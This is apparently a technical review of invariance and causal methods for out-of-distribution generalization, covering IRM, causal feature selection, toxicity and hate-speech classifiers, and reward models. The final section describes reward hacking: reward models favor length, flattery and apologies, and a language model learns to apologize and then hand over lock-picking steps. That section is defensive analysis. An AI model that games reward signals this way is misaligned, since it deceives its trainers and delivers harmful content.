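The choice of training environments matters as much as the choice of dataset, because it can make the same dataset a hard test or an easy one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on Colored MNIST with an extra training environment. If color matches the label 70% of the time in that environment, the methods still do far worse on digits with reversed colors than in the other environments. If the extra environment itself has mostly reversed colors, most of that difference disappears.

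Benchmarks may also have too few environments for invariance methods to work with. PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita each provide three for training. Nguyen and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST with rotated digits and increased the number of training environments without changing the total amount of data. With three or five environments, CORAL's accuracy was about 51%, barely better than guessing. With nine, it reached 72%. More variety helped, but the experiment didn't include ERM, so we can't tell whether CORAL's penalty was responsible. The strongest penalty gave the worst results with nine or more environments, apart from one near-tie at eleven.

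The defense explains why invariance methods have done worse than ordinary training on photographs, but it doesn't show that they would do better on harm. If the correlations in a toxicity classifier's data weaken only slightly from one forum to another, ordinary training will usually be the better choice. But correlations seem more likely to reverse in harm data than in wildlife photographs, because people who post abuse adapt to filters.

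### Problems with how researchers train and test IRM

Zhang and colleagues also found faults in the experiments that had favored IRM. The standard Colored MNIST experiment computes each training step from all 50,000 images, which can leave a network stuck at a poor solution. Using about 1,000 images per step raised the average accuracy of seven IRM-type methods from 67.0% to 68.4% and nearly eliminated the differences between them. One variant that had scored about two points below standard IRM then matched it, so some published rankings of these methods may reflect the number of images used per step.

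Testing in a single environment is a more serious problem. In Colored MNIST's only test environment, a network that reversed the training link between color and label would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best invariant rule. Zhang and colleagues tested each network in 19 environments, where color matched the label between 5% and 95% of the time. In the standard test environment, a variant called IRM-Game beat Fishr, and Fishr beat the original IRM method. In environments where color matched the label more than 60% of the time, the order was reversed. The original IRM method had the best average of the three.

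The invariance method still did better than ordinary training on this dataset in the broader test. ERM averaged 49% across the 19 environments, with a 91-point gap between its best and worst results. IRM with smaller training steps averaged 68%, with a 2-point gap.

Larger networks reduced the advantage. The standard experiment uses a small network with 390 units in its middle layer, and nearly all the methods became less accurate when Zhang and colleagues made that layer bigger. Two variants designed for large networks and one that Zhang and colleagues invented held up best. Even the largest network tested was tiny compared with a language model.

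## Do causal features transfer better when predicting social outcomes?

IRM and V-REx have to find stable features themselves, so their poor benchmark results might only show that they are bad at finding causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features more directly. They chose the likely causes by hand, using published research on each subject, and trained ordinary models on those features alone. Their 16 tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models that used all the available features were the most accurate in new environments, or tied for most accurate within the margin of error.

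### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to influence it. For income, only age, sex, race and place of birth qualified. A wider group of "arguably causal" features adds those that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them. Education raises people's income, for example, but people also need income to pay for college. Anti-causal features are likely effects of the outcome, such as enrollment in Medicaid, which requires a low income. Some features, such as marital status, fit none of these groups.

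Here are four of the tasks. The arguably causal features include the causal ones. The last column gives the rough range of accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plotted for the new environment.

| Outcome | New environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 60–80% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 95–96% |
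| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 87–89% |

The choice of features could make a difference of about 20 points when predicting income. It made almost no difference for diabetes, because a model that predicts nobody has the disease is already right about 83% of the time. When Nastl and Hardt gave equal weight to people with and without diabetes, even the best models scored only around 55%. Their conclusions also held under this measure.

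They tried 12 learning methods on each task, or 23 if the task had at least two usable training environments, and tested 50 combinations of settings for each method. They chose the settings using held-out examples from the training environments.

The causal features often contained too little information to be useful. In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on them essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone. Their accuracy was also no more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment for models with all features than for models with only causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted that every patient would survive. The lack of added stability is more damaging to the causal view than the low accuracy, since stability was supposed to make up for the lost accuracy.

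Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, such as the number of weeks an unemployed person had worked in the past year. Used alone, these features did no better than a constant answer in familiar environments, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in new environments on all five tasks.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reran some of the tasks and reported average accuracies in new environments. These averages show where most of the gain came from.

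| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

Adding the arguably causal features accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the rest, which should include most of the spurious features, made little difference. This is easier to reconcile with causal theory than the headline result is. The theory requires all of the direct causes, and age, sex, race and birthplace are clearly not the only causes of a person's income. However, some of the arguably causal features may also be effects of income, so the table doesn't show that causes alone are enough.

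### Letting algorithms choose

Nastl and Hardt also tested five methods designed to find causal or invariant relationships, including IRM and V-REx, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy usually fell between the accuracies of standard models trained on the two causal selections. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found roughly the same causes as the researchers did, or may have learned very little.

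Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks. On four of them, including income and food stamps, it found no set of features whose relation to the outcome was the same in every training environment. On voting, it selected no features as causes. On unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked the previous week, though the second is an effect of unemployment.

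The four rejections are the study's most direct evidence that these data contained no stable rule. They aren't conclusive, because the income test used more than 120,000 people, and with a sample that large a test can reject a set of features over a difference too small to matter. A test can also reject the true causes if its statistical model has the wrong form.

Two older causal discovery algorithms rarely returned any causes. For diabetes, both selected only high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect of the disease.

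### Checking for sorting mistakes

Nastl and Hardt say they probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to see whether these mistakes could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, and added other features to the arguably causal group one at a time. For 14 of the tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets of the features.

Subsets of the features clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether students at unfamiliar schools would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Models did better without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding, even though the skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result, but the mix of skills differs a lot between schools, so the models may have learned mostly about skills that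 the new schools rarely tested.

### Hidden causes that change

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the features and the outcome. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When such a factor changes between environments, it violates one of the conditions for identifying a stable rule.

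They demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. IRM and V-REx produced the same wrong slope as ordinary training. Giving the model statistics about each environment, such as the feature's average, recovered the upward slope, and adding a proxy for the hidden factor improved predictions further. These statistics don't require labels, so a developer could calculate them for a new environment before anyone had judged any cases there.

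Reddy and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their slides, an ordinary neural network averages 80.89% accuracy in new environments across five tasks, and IRM averages 65.48%.

| Task | Ordinary network | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.75% | 50.85% |
| Food stamps | 82.00% | 78.01% |
| Diabetes | 83.22% | 43.48% |
| Income | 81.46% | 60.20% |
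| Unemployment | 96.04% | 94.84% |
| Average | 80.89% | 65.48% |

Diabetes accounts for about half of the gap, and IRM's score there has a standard deviation of 31.9 points over five runs. Its average score and spread are exactly what would result if IRM predicted no diabetes for everyone in two runs and diabetes for everyone in the other three. On food stamps, income and unemployment, its accuracy was the same in all five runs to two decimal places, which suggests that it made the same prediction for everyone on each of those tasks too. So the 15-point gap probably shows that IRM's training failed, and it is only weak evidence about how well an invariant rule would have transferred.

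The paper also introduces a sign-consistency measure, intended to show which quantities improve along with accuracy. One is conditional informativeness, which is how much a model's features reveal about the outcome once the environment is known. It should rise as accuracy improves. Another is concept shift, measured as how much the environment reveals about the outcome once the features are known, which should fall.

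Reddy and colleagues compare models trained on the causal, arguably causal and full sets of features, which makes three pairs of a smaller set $s$ and a larger set $t$. For a quantity $m$, let $\sigma_m$ be $+1$ if it should rise and $-1$ if it should fall, and let $\mu_s$ be its average value with feature set $s$. The score for one task is

$$C_m = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{(s,t)}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\sigma_m(\mu_t^{\text{train}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}})>0\}+\mathbf 1\{\sigma_m(\mu_t^{\text{test}}-\mu_s^{\text{test}})>0\}\Big].$$

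Each task's score is the share of six comparisons, three in familiar environments and three in new ones, in which the quantity moved in the right direction. The final score is the average over tasks. For conditional informativeness, XGBoost scored 0.89, IRM 0.78, the ordinary network 0.75 and V-REx 0.64. For concept shift, every method scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

The measure's formula counts how often a quantity improves when the model receives more features. It doesn't include accuracy, although the paper describes the measure as counting improvements that accompany better accuracy. Extra features seldom reduce the information available about the outcome, so high scores for informativeness are unsurprising. These scores also don't track accuracy between methods, because IRM scored higher than the ordinary network but was about eight points less accurate in new environments.

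The paper's main theorem has a gap as well. Write $I(A;B)$ for how much $A$ reveals about $B$, and $\Phi$ for the model's features. Then

$$I(Y;\Phi) = I(Y;\Phi\mid E) + I(Y;E) - I(Y;E\mid\Phi).$$

The last term is concept shift, which IRM tries to reduce to zero. According to the theorem, the last two terms cancel when a hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome. A model should then learn each environment's own relationships instead of a single invariant one. But the proof effectively assumes that the terms cancel. It relies on two inequalities, one that makes $I(Y;E)$ at least as large as the concept shift and another that, once rearranged, makes it at most as large.

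The estimates of concept shift can't be right either. For seven of the eight tasks they lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but the outcomes are yes-or-no, so nothing can reveal more than one bit of information about them. Hidden factors are still a very plausible explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. The simulation shows how hidden factors could cause such results, but these measurements don't show that they did.

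### Causal features that were not stable

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) defend causal theory by questioning whether the hand-picked features met the theory's conditions. They examined income, voting and public health coverage, the three tasks where causal features had done worst relative to the full feature set. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots to check how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments.

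Several features labeled causal changed the most. Race and place of birth had large shifts in the income data, as did age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the health coverage data. Many features without a causal label hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors disturbed the relationships. In their view, the study shows that "the assumptions of causal generalization do not hold" in these data, and leaves open whether causal predictors transfer better when those assumptions hold.

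They add a synthetic test in which the outcome is

$$y = a x + s\, b^{\top} r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the other features, and the noise has variance 1. During training, $s$ is 1. If it is still 1 in testing, a regression on all the features wins. If it becomes −1, so that the other features' relation to the outcome reverses, a regression on $x$ alone wins.

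As a simple case, suppose there is one other feature, with $b = 1$, and that the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited training data, the expected squared errors are $1 + (1-s)^2$ for the regression on both features and $1 + s^2$ for the regression on $x$ alone, so the regression on $x$ alone predicts better only when $s < 1/2$.

| Value of $s$ in testing | Both features | Causal feature only |
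|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no relation left) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causal predictor therefore does better once the relation falls below half its original strength, even before it reverses. But in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, which used a different causal system, the full set of features did best unless the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome.

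The synthetic test shows that stable features transfer well, but it doesn't show that causal features are stable. $x$ and $r$ enter the equation in the same way, and $x$ transfers better only because its coefficient stays fixed. If we swapped the labels, the "causal" feature would fail, which is what Machlanski and colleagues found in the income data.

They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check would improve the predictor but make the original question circular, since features chosen for stability would naturally transfer well. It would also require data from the new environment, or a guess that features that were stable in training will stay stable. The plots are also limited because they show one feature at a time, and a cause's relation to the outcome can change merely because another cause has become more common.

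Both sides accept the mathematics. Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. Machlanski and colleagues say much the same in their reply. But the two groups disagree about what should follow. Nastl and Hardt recommend training the best possible model on every feature, and think advocates of causal methods now need to produce real datasets where those methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues want more study of hidden confounders, the kinds of shift to expect, and stable features that aren't causes.

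The defense of causal theory, that some causes may go unrecorded, is discouraging for judgments about social harm. Economists have studied the causes of income for generations, yet a careful selection of features based on their work still didn't give a stable predictor across regions of one country. Nastl and Hardt note that this would not surprise social scientists. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. An unrecorded cause, such as the supply of good teachers, may explain the difference, but a system can't use a cause that isn't in its data. The causes of a judgment that a comment is abusive are less well understood than the causes of income, and platforms record fewer of them.

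### When people act on the prediction

All 16 tasks compare groups or places that already differed. None tests what happens when someone uses the predictions to change how people are treated, which Nastl and Hardt consider one of the more promising settings for causal methods.

Their example is a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The data came from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that used every feature would correctly predict that these patients were likely to survive, but a doctor who relied on it might send them home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

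Comparing hospitals might not expose the mistake, because they commonly sent asthma patients to intensive care. An invariance method could therefore treat asthma as a stable sign of low risk, and avoiding the harm requires knowing why those patients survived.

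## Tests on abusive and toxic text

Adragna and colleagues ran a test very similar to the forum example on real text. They used news-site comments that annotators had marked for toxicity and for mentions of identity groups. For each of four groups, they built three environments in which half the comments were toxic and half were about the group. The two labels matched, meaning that a comment was either both toxic and about the group or neither, for 80% and 90% of comments in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. These are the same rates as on forums A, B and C.

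A pretrained language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on those numbers with either ERM or IRM.

| Comments about | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
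| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM did 5 to 10 points better in the test environment for three groups and no better for the fourth. Its test scores are still poor, since guessing would be right half the time. To estimate what was achievable, Adragna and colleagues trained a classifier on comments that mention no identity group, and it was right 80.3% of the time.

IRM was also fairer than ERM by most of their measures. One measure averaged the gaps in false-alarm rate and missed-toxicity rate between comments about a group and other comments. For comments about Black people, this average fell from 49.6 points with ERM to 29.8 with IRM. The gap in how often the classifier called comments toxic also fell for this group, from 10.3 points to 2.4, but for comments about LGBTQ people it rose from 2.3 to 4.3.

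When the researchers explicitly added to the classifier's input whether each comment was about Black people, ERM's test accuracy fell by another 9 points and IRM's by only 2. So IRM relied less than ERM on which group a comment was about. The stable feature it relied on instead was probably comment length. In a further experiment, the researchers represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors, which differ only in that sums tend to grow with the length of the comment. IRM scored 62.3% in the test environment with sums and 50.0% with averages. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, and Adragna and colleagues warn that it would be a worse guide on Twitter, which limits how long a post can be.

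### How much the construction matters

Adragna and colleagues created both the strong correlation and its reversal by choosing which comments to include. In the original data, the odds that a comment is toxic are about three times as high for comments about Black identity as for comments overall. In the two training environments, the odds are 16 and 81 times as high for such comments as for other comments. The researchers also chose settings such as the penalty strength partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a platform couldn't do.

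They suggest that the subforums of a site like Reddit might naturally differ in similar ways, but they didn't test this. Their experiment changed only a spurious correlation. All the labels came from the same annotation project, so the experiment gives no evidence about forums with different standards.

### Group reweighting in CivilComments

The CivilComments task in the WILDS benchmark uses comments from the same source but doesn't build in a reversal. Koh and colleagues sorted the comments into 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. They report each model's worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any group.

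Several of their methods use group labels in training. Reweighting samples equally from every group, which amounts to minimizing the average of the groups' errors. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the largest of them:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} R_g(f) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_f \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g$ is the error on group $g$ and $G$ is the number of groups.

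| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | Toxic or not | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Toxic or not | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | Toxic or not, mentions Black identity or not | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | Same four groups | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | Same four groups | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | Same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

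IRM scores ten points higher than ERM here, but almost none of that gain comes from its invariance penalty. Koh and colleagues built their version of IRM on top of reweighting, which scores 66.2% by itself. Of the penalty strengths they tried, the weakest worked best.

This was not a fair test of invariance either. The four groups served as IRM's environments, so every comment in an environment had the same label. The best classifier for any one environment therefore gives that label to everything. A single classifier could be the best in both toxic and harmless environments only if it used a feature that predicted the label perfectly.

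Most of the improvement over ERM came from balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels rather than from accounting for identity. Toxic comments are a small minority of the data, and ERM did worst on them, so balancing the labels alone raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The Group DRO model that balanced only the labels still wrongly flagged 28% of harmless comments mentioning Black people, compared with 7% of those mentioning Christians. Also grouping comments by whether they mentioned Black people helped slightly with those comments, but it made the models less accurate on some others, including harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

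Reweighting can produce the same classifier as IRM. Suppose we sort the comments on forum A into four groups, by whether they are abusive and whether they mention the identity group, and give each group equal total weight. After weighting, abuse is equally common in comments with and without a mention, so mentions don't help predict it and the classifier learns the insult rule. Reweighting needs only forum A, whereas IRM needs a second forum for comparison.

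Reweighting requires a person to specify which feature is spurious, whereas IRM is supposed to identify it from the environments. If the misleading feature were capital letters, balancing mentions would not correct for it. If we balanced insults by mistake, the classifier would ignore insults and rely on mentions. Choosing the feature by hand is often reasonable for toxicity because platforms know many of the groups that their filters treat unfairly.

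CivilComments also contains no new environments, since every group in the test data also appears in the training data, as *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out. Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model does when the mix of comments changes but the labeling rule does not. The paper's method, Fish, favors changes to a network that help in several environments at once. Its worst-group accuracy was 4 points higher than the best earlier WILDS result.

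Better pretraining also helped. The WILDS tests used a small model, DistilBERT. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was a third to nearly a half smaller for newer language models than for DistilBERT with robust training. WILDS does include a text task with new environments, in which models predict the star ratings that reviewers not seen in training gave to products. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy, ERM was right 53.8% of the time and IRM 52.4%.

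### From artificial sentences to natural ones

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, made the data more natural step by step to see how IRM's advantage changed. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This task doesn't involve judging harm, but its standard datasets contain well-known spurious features. For example, negation in the second sentence often goes with the label "contradiction," so a model can guess the answer without using the first sentence.

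In every experiment, a spurious feature matched the label 70% or 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table shows scores on test examples where that feature points to the wrong answer. The last row gives F1 scores out of 100, and the others give accuracies.

| Sentences | Spurious feature | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | An added letter | 0% | 100% |
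| Real | An added marker | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real | Clues in the second sentence | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real | Words shared by both sentences | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The gap between ordinary training and IRM shrinks from 100 points to 4.3 and then to 2.5 or less. One reason is that the spurious feature helps ordinary training less with real sentences. In the artificial data, the true rule matched the training labels only about 75% of the time, while the added letter matched 85%. With real sentences, a model trained without any markers was right about 89% of the time, while the markers matched the labels only 80%. IRM also still relied on the markers to some extent.

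IRM also had drawbacks. It was about two points less accurate than ERM on examples with no clues in the second sentence. It did worse than ERM on the natural spurious features when the researchers cut the training data enough, and some runs fell to near-chance accuracy. It did no better than ERM on one set of difficult examples built by other researchers, and worse on another. Dranker and colleagues suggest that IRM protects only against the kinds of bias that its training environments expose.

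The newer *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) looks much more favorable to IRM. It compared the methods on book reviews, news articles and film plots, with spurious features created in three ways: as effects of the label, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting which examples to keep. IRM was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations of text and feature type when the features' correlation with the label reversed, and 2 to 12 points less accurate when it didn't.

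They also used real biographies, in which a person's gender can hint at their profession. They selected the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in testing. Over ten pairs of professions, accuracy averaged 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

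These results are consistent with the smaller gains in the earlier study because the conditions here favored IRM. The spurious features were strong and reversed completely, and in the biography experiment the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels, which made the real evidence less reliable than gender. Like Adragna and colleagues, they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which avoided the risk that a large network would satisfy the penalty without learning the stable rule.

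IRM had almost no advantage when the spurious feature was weaker and had its own meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to 5% of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%. Names of identity groups in toxic comments may be more like these actors' names than like meaningless markers, since a language model has already learned associations with those names.

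All of these experiments changed a spurious correlation and kept the labeling rule fixed.

### Separating hateful intent from style

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa et al., 2025) uses a causal diagram specific to hate speech. In it, an author's motivation, target and style together produce a post, and the context, including the platform, influences all three. The paper's classifier, CADET, has separate internal representations for motivation, target, style and context, and predicts whether a post is hateful from the one for motivation. Training switches the style from explicit to implicit or back, and penalizes any change in the prediction.

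The model was trained on explicit hate, such as slurs and open insults, and tested on implicit hate, such as sarcasm and stereotypes, and then the reverse. Here are the average F1 scores over four datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Explicit to implicit | Implicit to explicit |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (an ordinary language model, retrained) | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| HateWATCH (an earlier causal method) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
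| ShieldGemma 2B (a small guard model) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| CADET | 0.82 | 0.91 |

CADET's lead is large, but the comparison has problems. On one dataset, RoBERTa caught all the implicit hate, but only 14% of the posts it flagged were hateful. A classifier that flags everything would get these scores, so RoBERTa's training had probably failed. ShieldGemma has identical scores in both directions on three datasets, although each direction should have used different test posts. The paper also gives CADET's score on one dataset as 0.99 in a table and 0.90 in the text. The lower figure would reduce CADET's second average to 0.89.

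The test changed how people express hate, which breaks the link between slurs and the label, but it kept each dataset's labeling rule. In the paper's diagram, the label depends on the platform and wider context as well as the writer's motivation. A classifier that uses only motivation isn't designed to adapt when a platform's standards change, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it on such a change.

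Stronger language models can also improve transfer without a causal diagram. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Classifiers using text representations from NV-Embed, a large general-purpose model, outperformed earlier work by up to 20 points. The choice of model seems to matter less when the training and test posts come from the same dataset. In that setting, *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b classified 91.9% of posts from Gab and Reddit correctly, and the much smaller RoBERTa 91.0%.

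### When the labeling rule changes too

Datasets usually differ in their annotators and definitions as well as their text. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English hate-speech datasets and trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, on all of them using ordinary methods. They also repeated the training with each test dataset left out. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for five datasets, each on a yes-or-no question such as whether a post is hateful or offensive.

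| Test dataset | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Trained on other datasets | Trained on all datasets | GPT5-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
| HASOC19 (hate or offense) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| HatEval19 (hate against women or immigrants) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| OffensEval20 (offense) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
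| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |

Training on other datasets raised scores by about 6 points on average. GPT5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, did slightly better with only a prompt. Over all 17 tasks, which include finer categories and rewriting toxic text, GPT5-mini averaged 55.3. The retrained model averaged 56.4 without the test dataset in its training and 70.3 with it. Several of those tasks had no equivalent in the other datasets, so differing standards don't fully explain the 14-point difference.

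The effect of conflicting standards is clearer in some tasks. Three datasets ask whether abuse has a specific target. Annotators answered yes for 51% of the training examples in one dataset, but for 85% and 88% in the other two. On all three tasks, the model did worse after training on other datasets than with no training, and Edman and colleagues suspect differences in guidelines or in how researchers collected the posts. They did not test an invariance method. Thirty-six datasets would give IRM far more environments than it has had in the other tests on text, but where annotators follow different rules, IRM would tend to discard useful features, as it did with the reclaimed slur.

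Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of changing datasets from the effect of changing languages. They trained a multilingual model on one English dataset and tested it on another that contains English, French and Arabic posts. The drop in F1 on the English posts measures the dataset effect, and any further drop on the French or Arabic posts measures the language effect. The dataset effect was much larger.

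That dataset effect reflects both new text and a new labeling rule. To make the labels comparable, the researchers counted a post in the second dataset as offensive unless annotators had marked it only as "normal," so even a post marked only "fearful" counted as offensive. This made 88% of the second dataset's English test posts offensive, compared with about a third of the posts in the first dataset. Training on both datasets raised scores on the second by 8 to 43 points but lowered them on the first by 3 to 4. Conflicting labeling rules could cause such a loss, although Ren and colleagues attribute it to the model having to divide its capacity among languages.

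Neither study had one dataset's annotators relabel posts from another, which would separate changes in the labeling rule from changes in the text. The same method would work for changes over time, but CivilComments is poorly suited to testing those because most of its comments were written within about a year.

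## Reward models trained to ignore irrelevant features

The classifiers in those tests label text that people have already written. A reward model scores a language model's output during training, and the language model learns to produce any spurious feature that raises its score.

A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. It gives each response a score $r$, and the standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference into a probability:

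$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 4 means 98%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ for the responses people chose. This loss depends only on the difference in scores, not on which features produced it.

### How irrelevant features earn reward

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that an ordinary reward model's scores had a 0.53 correlation with response length, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such models also value structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery more than people do. Newer models still have some of these faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward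 models on questions whose answers each model could judge correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time.

Judgments of harm have their own misleading features. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) points out that language models usually apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies are associated with safe answers. It tested language models as safety judges, a job similar to a reward model's. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), apologetic wording flipped the judges' preferences by up to 98%. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges also make the opposite mistake, overrating the harm of a response that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops.

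Suppose someone asks how to pick a neighbor's lock. People prefer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a set of instructions. The preferred response both refuses and apologizes, so a reward model could fit this preference by rewarding either. If it rewards only the apology, it will score "I'm sorry you're having trouble. First, insert a tension wrench" above a refusal with no apology. A language model trained on those scores would learn to apologize and then give the instructions.

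### Crome

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to prevent this by adding training pairs. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model reads a question with two answers and names five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. For each attribute, it makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better, while trying to change nothing else. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original, and the better version carries the "preferred" label.
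3. Crome also takes pairs of answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A filter discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two answers' scores. The training objective is

$$\min\; -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

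with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error that would push tied answers apart. This version matches the paper's description.) The second sum is smallest when tied answers have equal scores.

To see what a reward model learns from a tie label, suppose we add the pair "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "I can't help with that" to the lock example and label it a tie. The table compares three reward models that fit the original choice equally well.

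| Points for refusing | Points for apologizing | Loss on the original choice | Loss on the tie | Blunt refusal's lead over apologetic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 2.02 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 4 |

The original choice can't distinguish the three models, but the tie favors the one that gives no points for apologizing.

This tie keeps the content fixed and changes only the style. Srivastava and colleagues tested ties like this, made by rewriting a rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content. The rewriting is imperfect, so their main version uses the unrelated questions instead. For example, both answers about the lock might appear under a question about boiling eggs, where neither is useful. These ties teach a weaker lesson because, according to the paper, a model that overrates bullet points learns to reward them only when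 the answer is relevant. It could likewise keep rewarding apologies in relevant answers.

The Crome paper compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. It uses RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Here is the accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions for models that use the Bradley–Terry formula.

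| Underlying language model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% |
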